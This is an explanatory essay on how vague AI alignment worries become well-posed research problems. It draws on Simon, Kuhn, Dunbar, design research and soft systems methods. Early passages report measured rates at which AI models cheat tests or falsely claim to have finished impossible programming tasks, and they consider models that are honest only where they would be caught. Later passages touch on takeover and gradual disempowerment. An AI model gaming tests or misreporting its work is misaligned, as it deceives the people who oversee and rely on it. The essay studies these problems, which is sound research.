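# How vague worries about AI alignment become well-posed research problems

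## What makes a research problem well posed

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to be able to tell whether they do. Much work in the field starts from worries that nobody knows how to test. One such worry is that an AI system may hand over work that looks finished but isn't. This worry is hard to dispute but just as hard to act on, because it leaves open which systems and what kind of work it concerns, how often would be too often, and what observation would show that the problem had gone away.

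A narrower version of the problem is to measure how often a model tries to cheat the tests or reports success when given a programming task that has no honest solution. Every report of success is false, so the experimenter needs no expert to judge the code. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites two such measurements by developers. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and the two figures can't be used to rank the models because they count different things. But a developer who lowers such a rate has a concrete result that a rival can check.

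The worry arises from the way developers build these systems. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust the numbers until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Then they train it further with rewards. People rate its answers or a program checks them, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes the model's aims down in code. If a false answer earns the same rating as a true one, that rating does not favour the truth. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for an internal audience at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones.

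### Simon's six characteristics

The best-known attempt to say what a vague problem lacks is half a century old. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether the AI programs of his day could handle problems that people called ill structured. The term was a leftover category, he noticed: people applied it to whatever was not well structured. So he began from the other end, with the idea of a problem space, meaning the set of states a solver can consider and the moves that lead from one to another. A problem is well structured, he proposed, to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics:

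1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and those that a solver may only want to think about.
4. Anything the solver can come to know about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
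5. If the solver has to act in the outside world, the representation predicts the effect of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this holds at practicable cost, with a reasonable amount of computing and search.

Hardly any problem meets every requirement on the list. Simon tried it on the two cases that looked safest. One was finding proofs in formal logic, where a mechanical proof checker provides an excellent test and the solver doesn't need an accurate model of the outside world. But a good prover, human or machine, goes beyond the problem space it started in. It may reason about the logic from outside, fill in a truth table, or borrow the plan of an earlier proof that looks similar. A strict reading of the fourth characteristic allows these methods only if someone specified them beforehand, which makes finding proofs an ill-structured problem for at least some solvers.

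Chess fails to be well posed for a different reason. "Best move" has an exact meaning in principle, but finding it would mean following every continuation to the end of the game, which no player can do. A program instead maximises an evaluation function, a formula that gives positions an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose. Simon pointed out that one can easily define a well-structured game of "chess" in which winning means maximising the formula, but that game isn't chess. Alignment researchers constantly meet the same gap between what they can measure and what they care about, and they call the measurable stand-in a proxy.

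Simon concluded that structure comes in degrees and depends on the solver, since what is "practicable" depends on the machine and how long someone is willing to wait. A problem can therefore gain structure without being reworded. When Simon wrote, the best chess programs were modest players. Programs now beat every human under the same rules because faster search and better evaluation have made more of the game practicable to analyze.

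Herbert Simon thought problems as the world presents them are best regarded as ill structured. He wrote that it was not much of an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers" (ISP is his abbreviation for ill-structured problem). For example, the General Problem Solver, a program he built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, could begin on a puzzle only after a person had put a good deal of thought into formalizing it. That person had to supply a test for the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, a set of operators that turn one state into another, a list of the differences between states, and a table that matched each difference with operators likely to reduce it.

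Simon disagreed with some critics who took this to mean that the preparation is the real problem solving and the rest is routine. He and Newell had argued that, if this were so, a person working through a series of similar puzzles would find only the first one a problem, because the problem space would be ready for the others. He granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. He described an architect as alternating between the two.

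### Hadamard, wicked problems and fields without a paradigm

Mathematicians use "well posed" in an older and stricter sense. Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for problems in the equations of physics: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only a little when the data change a little. Heat in a metal bar shows how the last condition can hold or fail. Let u(x, t) be the temperature at point x and time t, with ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² in suitable units. A ripple of the form sin(nx) shrinks by the factor e^(−n²t) over time t. Predicting later temperatures from present ones is well posed, since small measurement errors fade. Working out earlier temperatures from present ones is ill posed, because the factor becomes e^(n²t) and errors grow. With n = 5 and t = 1, an error in that ripple grows about 72 billion times.

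Hadamard's conditions apply to problems already stated as equations. A problem can be ill posed in his sense and still be well worth working on. The backward heat problem is ill posed, but its terms are all exact, and researchers have made steady progress on problems of that kind. A research problem also doesn't need a unique solution. Several different ways to prevent false reports of success would be welcome, and a proof that there is no way to prevent them would also be a result.

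Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, were far more pessimistic than Simon in a paper of the same year. They contrasted the "tame" problems of science and engineering with the "wicked" problems of social policy, and thought the search for a scientific basis for dealing with wicked problems was "bound to fail". They listed ten properties of wicked problems. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no rule that tells the planner when to stop. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, nobody can list them all in advance, and there is no immediate test for any of them. Each wicked problem is essentially unique and can be seen as a symptom of another. It can be explained in several ways, and the explanation people choose determines how they try to resolve it. Every attempt has consequences that the planner cannot undo, so the planner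 "has no right to be wrong". Rittel and Webber did not think the missing structure could be added piece by piece, as Simon's solver does, because the people affected want different things and will not agree on a test.

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied the climate policy term "super wicked" to AI. The term describes problems in which time is running out, no central authority exists, those trying to end the problem also cause it, and decision makers prefer short-term benefits. He placed strategy for artificial general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy of such problems and suggested that it might need a new class, "super, super wicked", though he added that the wording was insignificant and that the distinction might be too.

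Arrhenius and Roussos argue in *The wicked, wicked problems* that "wicked" is a dramatic label with no clear conditions for its use or clear consequences for research or policy. The ten properties fit every social problem when read loosely and almost none when read strictly. They also object to how the term contrasts social problems with scientific ones. Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and test, and the economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel prize for field experiments on poverty, a subject on which science was supposed to have little to offer.

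This is a persuasive case against the label. But two of the ten properties, the lack of a test for solutions and the inability to undo an attempt, are specific, and alignment has both. Bowkis and colleagues observe that researchers cannot safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Later experiments correct a bad judgement in physics, but in alignment the correction may come only after a company has deployed the system. Asking about tests and feedback separately is more useful than calling the problem wicked.

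Thomas Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is about whole fields. A paradigm, in his sense, is a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model for further work. Before a field has a paradigm, each writer has to rebuild the field from its foundations, and writers argue with rival schools as much as they study nature. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some treated attraction and generation by friction as basic and put off studying conduction. Others treated repulsion as equally basic, and still others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Observers could not tell which facts mattered. Almost none of the early descriptions mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce looked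 mechanical rather than electrical.

Several researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the best argument for his theory and ended most of the dispute about electricity. His theory became the paradigm even though it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

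Alignment researchers often apply Kuhn's idea to their own field. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail takes the word to mean that researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail holds that researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. It works on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, and so frames many of its research problems as searches for definitions.

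Even that agreement seems limited across alignment as a whole. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called alignment. Under "task reliability", an aligned system does what its developers want. Under "social judiciousness", researchers judge the deployed system in its social setting, by whether it creates or worsens harmful trends. "Takeover avoidance" concerns the goals of future, very capable systems that might escape human control. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer things up improves reliability, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes the model more competent without making it safer.

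Alignment recently acquired a specialised journal, the Alignment Journal, which announced its first editorial board in 2026. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They also invite reports of attempts at formalisation (replacing an informal notion with a mathematical definition) that failed for a reason the author can state. The journal is weak evidence that alignment has a paradigm. Kuhn counted specialised journals among the usual signs that a field had received its first one, but he warned that the trappings of specialisation had since acquired a prestige of their own. The editors also decline without review any evaluation of a model's capabilities or tendencies that brings no theoretical or conceptual advance. That rule would exclude a bare count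 of false reports on impossible tasks, and plenty of alignment researchers regard such counts as central to their work.

The schools within a field can make progress together on some problems even if the field lacks a paradigm. For example, experimenters could see that the Leyden jar needed explaining without agreeing on what electricity was.

### Five questions

Simon's list of characteristics is the best starting point for judging a single alignment problem, but it needs some changes. The five questions below are this report's adaptation of it. A research problem that passes them counts here as well posed.

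1. Are the objects defined? Nobody can describe the states of a problem whose terms have no settled meaning. A mathematical definition will do, and so will an operational one, which says what measurement counts as evidence. Whether alignment as a whole could ever pass is in dispute; narrower notions can.
2. Is there a success test that others can apply? Simon wanted a mechanical procedure. In research it is enough that people other than the proposer can tell whether a solution works. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. On some fuzzy tasks human judgement is wrong in a systematic way, so agreement among the judges proves little.
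3. Are the permitted moves and assumptions stated? A solver has to know what it may change, what information it may use and what it may take for granted. Otherwise two groups can report success on what are really different problems.
4. Does feedback come at practicable cost? The cost includes danger as well as money and time. A team that wants a more capable model can train it, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. A team that wants a safer one can do this only with proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
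5. Is there a link to the worry? This means an argument that solving the precise problem would reduce the original concern. Simon's nearest equivalent is the demand that the representation predict the outside world with complete accuracy. No alignment experiment meets that, so the researcher has to argue for the connection, and others can attack the argument.

One of Simon's requirements does not belong on the list. He required that everything the solver can learn fit into problem spaces, which, read strictly, someone must define in advance. A research problem should not meet that condition, because much of the hope of solving it lies in someone bringing in an idea from elsewhere.

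Counting false reports on impossible programming tasks does well on most of the five criteria. The task, the tests and the model's final message are all well defined, although "cheating" needs a careful definition because programmers sometimes have an honest reason to change a test. Another laboratory can repeat the count, and a bad result harms nobody. The rules about allowed moves matter because, if developers may train on the tasks used for the count, the model can learn to admit failure only on those tasks.

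The experiment's weak point is its connection to the original worry. That worry included work that nobody can readily check, but the experiment can be scored cleanly because it uses tasks on which the experimenter already knows the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch, but warn that this could change as people give AI agents tasks that are harder to verify. A score of zero false reports on impossible tasks could come from a model that is honest everywhere or from one that is honest only where a false report is sure to be discovered.

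## How people work on problems that lack structure

Somebody had to decide what to count and what to leave out to turn the worry about unfinished work into a count of false reports. Psychologists and design researchers have studied people making similar decisions in problems about houses, harvests and genes. Most of their samples are small, and none consists of alignment researchers.

### Simon's architect

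Simon thought an ordinary problem solver can handle an ill-structured problem because it never has to face the whole problem at once. His main example was an architect designing a house without a standard plan. At the start she has no test for a good design and cannot list all her options. Simon's partial list of building materials alone included wood, reinforced concrete, ice and camel's hides. Her drawings and models will predict the finished building only roughly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

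The client tells the architect how many rooms he wants and names a budget, which, Simon remarked, she will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. The task reminds her of early decisions, such as the lot, the number of storeys and the type of frame. She divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. When she gets to the heating, she remembers or looks up requirements that she had no reason to consider before: 70°F indoors, perhaps −5°F outside on the coldest day, and the rate at which the walls lose heat. She now has a definite test and a short list of fuels and distribution systems to try on it. Her problem is well structured while she works on the heating, but the next component brings up requirements of its own, so Simon called the problem "well structured in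 the small, but ill structured in the large".

Two processes alternate in this account. One solves the current subproblem, much as the General Problem Solver would. The other retrieves new goals, constraints and options from memory, prompted by features of the work so far. The architect needs both because she can attend to only a few things at a time, and most of what she knows about houses is irrelevant to a boiler. Collecting all her knowledge at the start would not help, because she would still have to find the right piece at the right moment. Outside information can play the same role as memory. For example, when a robot finds that its surroundings differ from its internal map, it revises the map and continues with a slightly different problem.

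Simon took much of this from Walter Reitman, a psychologist who had recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue. The composer started with one main requirement, that the result be a fugue, which was itself only partly specified. He generated the other requirements as he worked. He divided the fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, then the exposition into thematic material and countermaterial, and the thematic material into a motive and its development.

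Dividing a problem is risky because the parts affect one another. An architect may meet a requirement early on, forget it, and break it while working on something else. She then misses the mistake because she tests the finished design only against the requirements she remembers. Simon thought that training reduces this danger by teaching architects to divide a house into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and to settle some matters, such as style, for the whole house first. The order of work also matters, because an architect who starts with the facade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

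Organisations can do more to keep the parts consistent. Simon quoted an account from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The naval chiefs laid down the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms, and the Director of Naval Construction sketched alternatives with a forecast of size and cost. Engineers then placed the propulsion machinery while another department placed the guns. Specialists in torpedoes, electricity, signals and boats followed. At the end, some requirements usually turned out to overlap, and the departments met to choose the compromises that would harm the ship least. Each of the fourteen or so departments involved had a fairly well-structured task, although the process as a whole had none of Simon's six characteristics of a well-structured problem.

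This suggests dividing a worry into parts that some specialist already knows how to handle, as alignment researchers do when they split up a safety case, and making somebody responsible for checking the parts against each other. This checking is easy to neglect in a research field, which has no equivalent of the naval chiefs and final conference in the battleship example. Simon made up the architect example, and the battleship example is one administrator's description, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it works.

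### When the problem changes during the work

Dorst (2006), in *Design Problems and Design Paradoxes*, objected that Simon had assumed what he needed to show. Simon wrote that each piece of the architect's task "soon converts itself" into a well-structured problem with the help of memory. Dorst argued that this conversion is the hard part of design and depends on how the designer interprets the situation. Each interpretation builds on the one before, so two architects with the same client can end up solving different problems, which makes it doubtful that there was one definite problem at the start. Dorst also found a gap in Simon's logic, since solving well-structured and ill-structured problems may be different activities even if structure comes in degrees.

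Dorst preferred to say that problem and solution evolve together. In an earlier study with Nigel Cross, he had found that designers try out partial solutions before they have settled on a problem, learn from them what the problem might be, and go back and forth until problem and solution match. He borrowed an example from Armand Hatchuel, a theorist of design and management. Friends looking for a good film in town have a problem to solve. If they decide to have a party instead, they must work out what sort of party they mean, what they need to find out, and how they will reach agreement.

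Dorst's own proposal, which he called a "fledgling theory", describes design as the resolution of paradoxes. In these paradoxes, several requirements are each valid but cannot all be met as they stand. For example, a product that cannot be moved must be there when someone needs it but take up no space when nobody does. The designer resolves the conflict by redefining the situation, and the result must satisfy everyone whose requirements conflicted.

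Dorst is right that Simon names the crucial step, the "noticing and evoking mechanism" box in his diagram, without explaining it. The objection is weaker against the rest of Simon's account, in which the problem space keeps changing and the outcome depends on who does the work and in what order. The main practical difference between the two accounts is where to start. Simon's suggests dividing the problem first, while Dorst's suggests trying a crude solution early, because the attempt may show that the problem was something else.

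Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, put the supposed difference between the two kinds of problem to an empirical test. He collected sixteen protocols, which are records of people thinking aloud as they work. Twelve came from professional designers and four from people solving puzzles. He reported a detailed analysis of five. An architect designed an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, a mechanical engineer designed a postal teller machine to go in it, and an instructional designer planned a course to teach lay people a computing system. Each session took two to three hours, with the experimenter playing the client. The other two protocols, from an older study by Newell and Simon, recorded students working on this sum, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5:

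DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The puzzle lends itself to deduction. In the last column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and the solver carries 1. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be either 0, or 9 with a carry. T is already 0, so E is 9. Overt deductions like these made up 41% of the puzzle solvers' statements but only 1.3% of the designers'. The designers mostly recalled something and adapted it, or drew plausible but uncertain conclusions.

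Goel also compared how the subjects divided up their problems. The architect worked with 34 modules, such as the roof, the doors and the flow of traffic, and made 83 of the 1,122 possible links from one module to another (34 × 33), or 7.4%. One puzzle solver worked with six modules, one for each column of the sum, and made six of the 30 possible links, or 20%. Goel concluded that the parts of a puzzle are more densely connected because its links are logical and the solver cannot ignore them, while a designer can choose which links to consider. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of modules, so a large project will nearly always have a low percentage. Per module, the architect made about 2.4 links and the puzzle solver made one.

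The designers tried to change the problem they were given, working on the client's expectations and the constraints until the task was closer to something they already knew how to do. Goel called this reversing the direction of the transformation, because the designer has a possible solution in mind and changes the starting point to suit it. The puzzle solvers never did this. A puzzle is defined by its rules, so someone who changes the given value of D is no longer solving that puzzle. In design, some constraints are laws of nature, which can't be negotiated but still allow many designs. Most of the others are matters of money, custom or taste, and these can be negotiated. An architect who persuades a client to renovate an old house instead of building a new one is still doing an architect's job.

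Goel compared professionals with undergraduates, so some of the differences may come from the people rather than the tasks. Five protocols are also too few to show what designers in general do. But the nature of the constraints explains why designers can renegotiate them and puzzle solvers cannot, and that explanation would hold for a sample of any size.

One suggestion is to sort the constraints on a research problem by why they hold, since a researcher may be able to change some of them. For example, people cannot check a long piece of AI-written work, but for some work a researcher can get around this by asking for the result in a form that a program can check. The risk is that researchers will change the problem to suit the methods they already have. An architect's client can refuse such a change, but nobody in a research field has that role, which is one reason why it matters so much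 to state how the research problem relates to the original worry.

People also hold on to the ideas they already have. Goel noted that designers rarely discard a solution they have begun, and instead work on it until it is complete. They can set one part aside and return to it with new information, whereas puzzle solvers who return from a false trail know only that the trail was false. Patience with a half-formed idea is often sensible when there are no wrong answers to eliminate. But it also leads people to keep bad formulations, and Simon had warned that people tend to fit new information into the categories they already use.

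### Changing the representation

Sometimes the best way to approach a problem is to describe it differently. The standard example is the mutilated checkerboard, an eight-by-eight board with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining board.

Suppose two opposite corners are cut from a chessboard, and people are asked whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Most people start by trying to lay the dominoes. This gets them nowhere, because there are too many arrangements to try. Even the complete board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways. The colours of the squares give a short proof that the covering is impossible. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one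 square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would have to cover 31 of each.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon used this puzzle in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They gave people different versions of the board, including a blank one, a coloured one, and one with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternating squares. People with the bread-and-butter board found the proof sooner than people with the blank one. The words add nothing to the logic, but they draw attention to how neighbouring squares form pairs. Kaplan and Simon also noted that it helps solvers without such a hint to look for what stays the same across all their failures. Every failed covering leaves over squares of the same colour, and solvers who notice this have most of what they need for the proof.

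When several attempts at a problem fail, it is worth asking what the failures share before trying another variation. The checkerboard experiment is good evidence that the way a problem is represented can make a large difference to an individual solver. It is much weaker evidence about open research problems. The experimenters chose the checkerboard because they knew it had a short proof, whereas someone working on a vague worry does not know whether a better description exists.

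Experts also looked for a better description of a less tidy problem, for which no proof was available. In 1983, James Voss and colleagues asked people to imagine being the Soviet minister of agriculture and having to raise crop productivity that had been low for several years. VanSickle (1992), in *Learning to Reason with Economics*, compares the answers of specialists with doctorates on the Soviet Union with those of students taking their first course in Soviet domestic policy. The students quickly listed specific obstacles, such as too little fertiliser, too few tractors and a harsh climate, and proposed a way to address each. The specialists began with the history and politics of the problem and usually turned it into a more general one, such as a political leadership with the wrong priorities or a country behind in technology.

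The specialists also found subproblems by working out the consequences of a proposal. More machinery and fertiliser would require more steel and chemicals, so the minister would need the support of the central planners for those industries. The students usually stopped after naming a solution.

Voss and colleagues also gave the problem to university chemists and to political scientists who did not work on the Soviet Union. Accounts of the results differ. VanSickle reports that both groups were more analytical than the students but reasoned more like them than like the specialists. Schunn and Anderson, in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, summarise a companion paper from the same year, in which both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time representing the problem, the chemists and students spent little, and only the Soviet specialists backed their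 proposals with long chains of argument. The two accounts agree about the chemists, whose training in one science did not make them good at restating a problem in another. They may have had the skill but not known enough about the subject to use it.

These studies suggest spending time on the history and causes of a worry before listing remedies, and asking what else would have to be true for each remedy to work. But they compare only how people argued, so they don't show whether the specialists' more general diagnoses were correct. An expert can also restate a problem too generally for anyone to act on. "The priorities of the leadership are wrong" may have been a better account of Soviet farming than "there are too few tractors", but it's harder to turn into a task.

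### What outsiders can contribute

Alignment draws people from mathematics, philosophy, psychology and economics, so it matters how much of a researcher's skill carries over to a new subject. In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. Most of them had never worked on this problem. Some were specialists in the psychology of the senses, some were established researchers in other parts of psychology, and others were graduate students or undergraduates. By Schunn and Anderson's account, both groups of established researchers worked more systematically than the students. They made sure they understood the question, chose a general type of study, and then filled in the details while mentally running through the study. But specialists rated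 the outsiders' designs well below those of fellow specialists. The outsiders' designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons.

Schunn and Anderson wanted to separate general from specialised skill more carefully, and to let people learn from results. They recruited four professors who studied memory, six from social and developmental psychology, and thirty undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants were given two theories and had to explain the spacing effect, in which people remember things better when they spread their practice out. In the first theory, memories become attached to the context in which people study, and spaced practice covers more contexts. In the second, the mind uses the gaps between past encounters to estimate how long it will need a memory, and forgets accordingly. Participants designed experiments on a computer by setting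 six variables, predicted the outcomes, and then saw simulated results. The simulation contradicted the first theory and broadly agreed with the second.

All ten professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among students with higher mathematics scores, 64% mentioned them while designing at least one experiment, compared with 6% of the other students. Over a third of the students justified their verdict on at least one theory by opinion alone, even though they had the results of their own experiments. Students also tended to change too many things at once to be able to interpret the results. Professors from outside memory research did as well on general skills like these as those who worked in the field.

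The memory researchers had an advantage because they knew what was likely to matter. They varied the type of memory test because they knew that many effects appear on one type and vanish on another, and they chose time intervals at which the two theories made different predictions. They ran 2.8 experiments on average, while the other professors ran 4.8. All four correctly rejected the first theory, which far fewer of the other participants did. The students came closer to the intended answer on the second theory, because the professors noticed results that did not quite fit the theory and were more reluctant to accept it.

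So a newcomer with research experience can help a field design clean tests, but should work with someone who knows why reasonable-looking tests fail there. The evidence for this is weak in places. The study had ten professors, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two groups in general skills. Schunn and Anderson therefore marked even results at p < 0.2, where psychologists normally require 0.05. Both groups were psychologists and shared much of their statistical training, so the result provides little evidence about a philosopher who moves into machine learning.

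A more serious limit for this section is that the experimenters did most of the structuring by supplying the question, the two theories and the six variables. The study measures how well people test ideas that someone else has already made testable. Schunn and Anderson say that it did not cover developing research questions or proposing theories.

### Analogies, surprises and laboratory meetings

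Kevin Dunbar's *How scientists think* describes a year he spent with four leading molecular biology laboratories at one American university, following 19 research projects to see where new ideas come from. He soon found that laboratory notebooks, papers and interviews left out much of the scientists' reasoning. The weekly meetings, in which one member presented recent results and the others questioned them, gave a far better record of it. He taped the meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after each one.

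In 16 meetings, Dunbar counted 99 analogies, and only two came from outside biology. Popular accounts of discovery favour such distant analogies, like Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. Of the other 97 analogies, 40 were to the same organism, often to an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, and 57 were to a different organism. Scientists who wanted a new hypothesis mostly turned to other organisms. If they did not know what a gene did in the malaria parasite, they might look for a similar gene with a known function in clams. They used both distant analogies to explain a point to colleagues. One compared a chance result from a technique for copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

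In psychological experiments, people often miss useful analogies because they focus on superficial resemblances, whereas the biologists often used deeper, structural ones. Dunbar and Blanchette (2001), in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition*, found in laboratory experiments that people used structural similarities more when asked to produce their own analogies and when the scenarios were complex. This makes it less likely that structural analogy is a special talent of eminent biologists.

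The lesson for a researcher with a vague problem is to look first at neighbouring problems that have the same structure and a known solution, and to ask what method solved them. Dunbar's biologists could enter a gene's sequence into a database to find similar genes, and 31 of their 57 analogies to other organisms came from such comparisons. Alignment researchers have no comparable index of problems and fewer solved problems close to their own, so they may have to use more distant analogies than the biologists did. Dunbar doubted that distant analogies belong to the early stage of a field, because his scientists hardly used any even when they were developing new concepts. But they were working in a mature science whose basic ideas they all shared.

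Unexpected results were common. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker analyzed four meetings of one laboratory, where the scientists reported experiments with 70 conditions in total. The scientists had made no prediction for 30 of these. Of the other 40, 22 came out as predicted and 18 did not. The group spent most of its time on the surprises, with 176 exchanges about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. Twelve of the 18 surprises led to new hypotheses. The scientists ignored some surprises, mainly early in a project when the result contradicted only a minor assumption about how to make the experiment work. The 18 out of 40 should not be taken as a general rate of surprise in science, because Dunbar and Baker picked this laboratory for having produced plenty of both expected and unexpected results.

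In one meeting, a surprising result changed the problem the group was working on. A postdoctoral researcher was studying immune cells that cause disease in the heart and others that cause disease in the joints. (Dunbar altered the details to protect the laboratory's identity.) Everyone assumed that each type of cell went only to its own organ, and that a single mechanism both let it in and started the disease. The researcher found both types in both places. The director asked how this had happened and got no answer. The director then asked what the two types had in common that would let them into the heart, a narrower question that people could work on. One person recalled a colleague's experiment, others drew inferences from it, and the group concluded that entering an organ and starting a disease must be separate processes. This gave them two mechanisms to look for and a new model that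 applied to a whole class of diseases.

Dunbar (1997), in *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories*, describes a sequence that fits this episode. By then he had more than 50 hours of recordings and had added four immunology laboratories. Scientists first try to classify a result under a concept they already have. If that fails, they try to link it to a known concept through a chain of causes, often using an analogy from a related organism. They propose a new concept only if that also fails. The order suggests that a young field would do well to try existing concepts before coining new terms, since people in such fields are often quick to coin a term for something that an existing one would cover.

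Groups also corrected individual members' conclusions. In one talk at a laboratory that studied HIV, the presenter drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. About 30% of the inferences in that laboratory combined premises from more than one person. Psychologists have often found that groups of strangers produce no more new ideas than the same people working alone. Dunbar argues that laboratory groups differ because their members share goals and background but each know slightly different things. This is a reason to show a half-formulated problem to a group with overlapping knowledge before putting much work into it.

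Dunbar studied only laboratories that were already famous. Ordinary laboratories may hold the same kind of meetings, so his study doesn't prove that the meetings make a laboratory successful. He attributed the famous laboratories' success to their leaders, who chose difficult topics and took risks while also running safer experiments.

Dunbar's finding that scientists forget key steps in their own reasoning may matter most to anyone trying to learn from past successes. He asked the postdoctoral researcher how the discovery had come about, first after a week and last after nine months, and the researcher never mentioned the analogies or colleagues' part in the reasoning. Other scientists had forgotten key steps within two days and were surprised to read the transcripts. If this is typical, a published account of how a vague problem became precise will usually omit some of the steps that made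 it precise, and a group that wants to repeat its successes would do well to record its meetings.

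## Soft systems methodology and cognitive mapping: setting out rival views of a problem

People who have to reorganise a hospital service or clean up a river often disagree about what they are trying to achieve, unlike the biologists Dunbar recorded, who argued about their results but agreed on what they were trying to find out. In the 1970s and 1980s, operations researchers developed what became known as problem structuring methods to help such people. Soft systems methodology and cognitive mapping are two of the most widely used.

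### Where mathematical models stopped helping

Operations research grew out of the Second World War. Its practitioners model the factors that affect a decision in order to find a better option, such as a cheaper schedule for an oil refinery. Mingers and Rosenhead (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, trace the new methods to long dissatisfaction with these models. The mathematics could begin only once people had agreed on a clear problem, and the textbooks offered little guidance on how to reach agreement. When the parties saw the situation differently, there was no single right model to build.

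*Soft OR Comes of Age* (Mingers, 2011) describes some typical cases. In 1997, a health authority in Manchester wanted a "service specification" for children's services in Salford. Nobody had agreed what a service specification was or which services it should cover, and the agencies were known to disagree about how the services should develop. In Chennai, engineers had repeatedly worked on the polluted Cooum River, but their projects helped only locally and briefly, because the causes included poverty, population growth and quarrels over jurisdiction. In such cases, the parties succeed when they agree on something to do. A mathematical model may then be useful, and Mingers favours combining soft and mathematical methods.

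At Lancaster University, Peter Checkland worked on a programme that tried to apply systems engineering to management. A systems engineer asks what the system is and what its objectives are, then designs it to meet them. Checkland learned from his own failures that managers often had a problem precisely because they could not answer those two questions, as he recalls in *Soft Systems Methodology* (2000). His example of incompatible objectives is the European Community's agricultural policy, which was supposed to raise productivity, protect farm jobs and serve consumers, all with equal priority. Progress on any one came at the expense of the others.

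A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked the Lancaster team how to improve the Concorde project. The team assumed that Concorde was an engineering project. But when Britain and France agreed to build the aircraft, President de Gaulle was blocking Britain's entry to the European Common Market, and he treated the project as a test of Britain's sincerity. Checkland came to think that a model of Concorde as a political project might have been at least as useful.

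He traced his original approach to Simon, who had described management as making decisions in pursuit of goals. But the architect in Simon's example has only one client, who can tell her which requirements he cares about.

### Gradual disempowerment

People disagree in this way about gradual disempowerment, the alignment worry that humans will lose influence over their institutions as those institutions delegate more and more to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel, or even to malfunction.

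Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, they argue, for two reasons. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions need people. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who are willing to follow orders. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions lose this reason to look after people, and the deliberate methods weaken too, since an employer who can replace strikers with software need not listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live off oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. (They call the result a loss of "alignment", applying to whole societies a word that elsewhere in this report refers to AI systems.)

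Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state share out the wealth AI produces would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens who live on state payments lose their leverage as taxpayers and give the state leverage over them. They might remain rich in absolute terms but lose their say in how their society develops or, worse, be unable to afford land, energy and food. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reduces the argument to two trends. Competition forces people to delegate to technology they do not understand, and institutions made mostly of AI agents may drift away from what people value.

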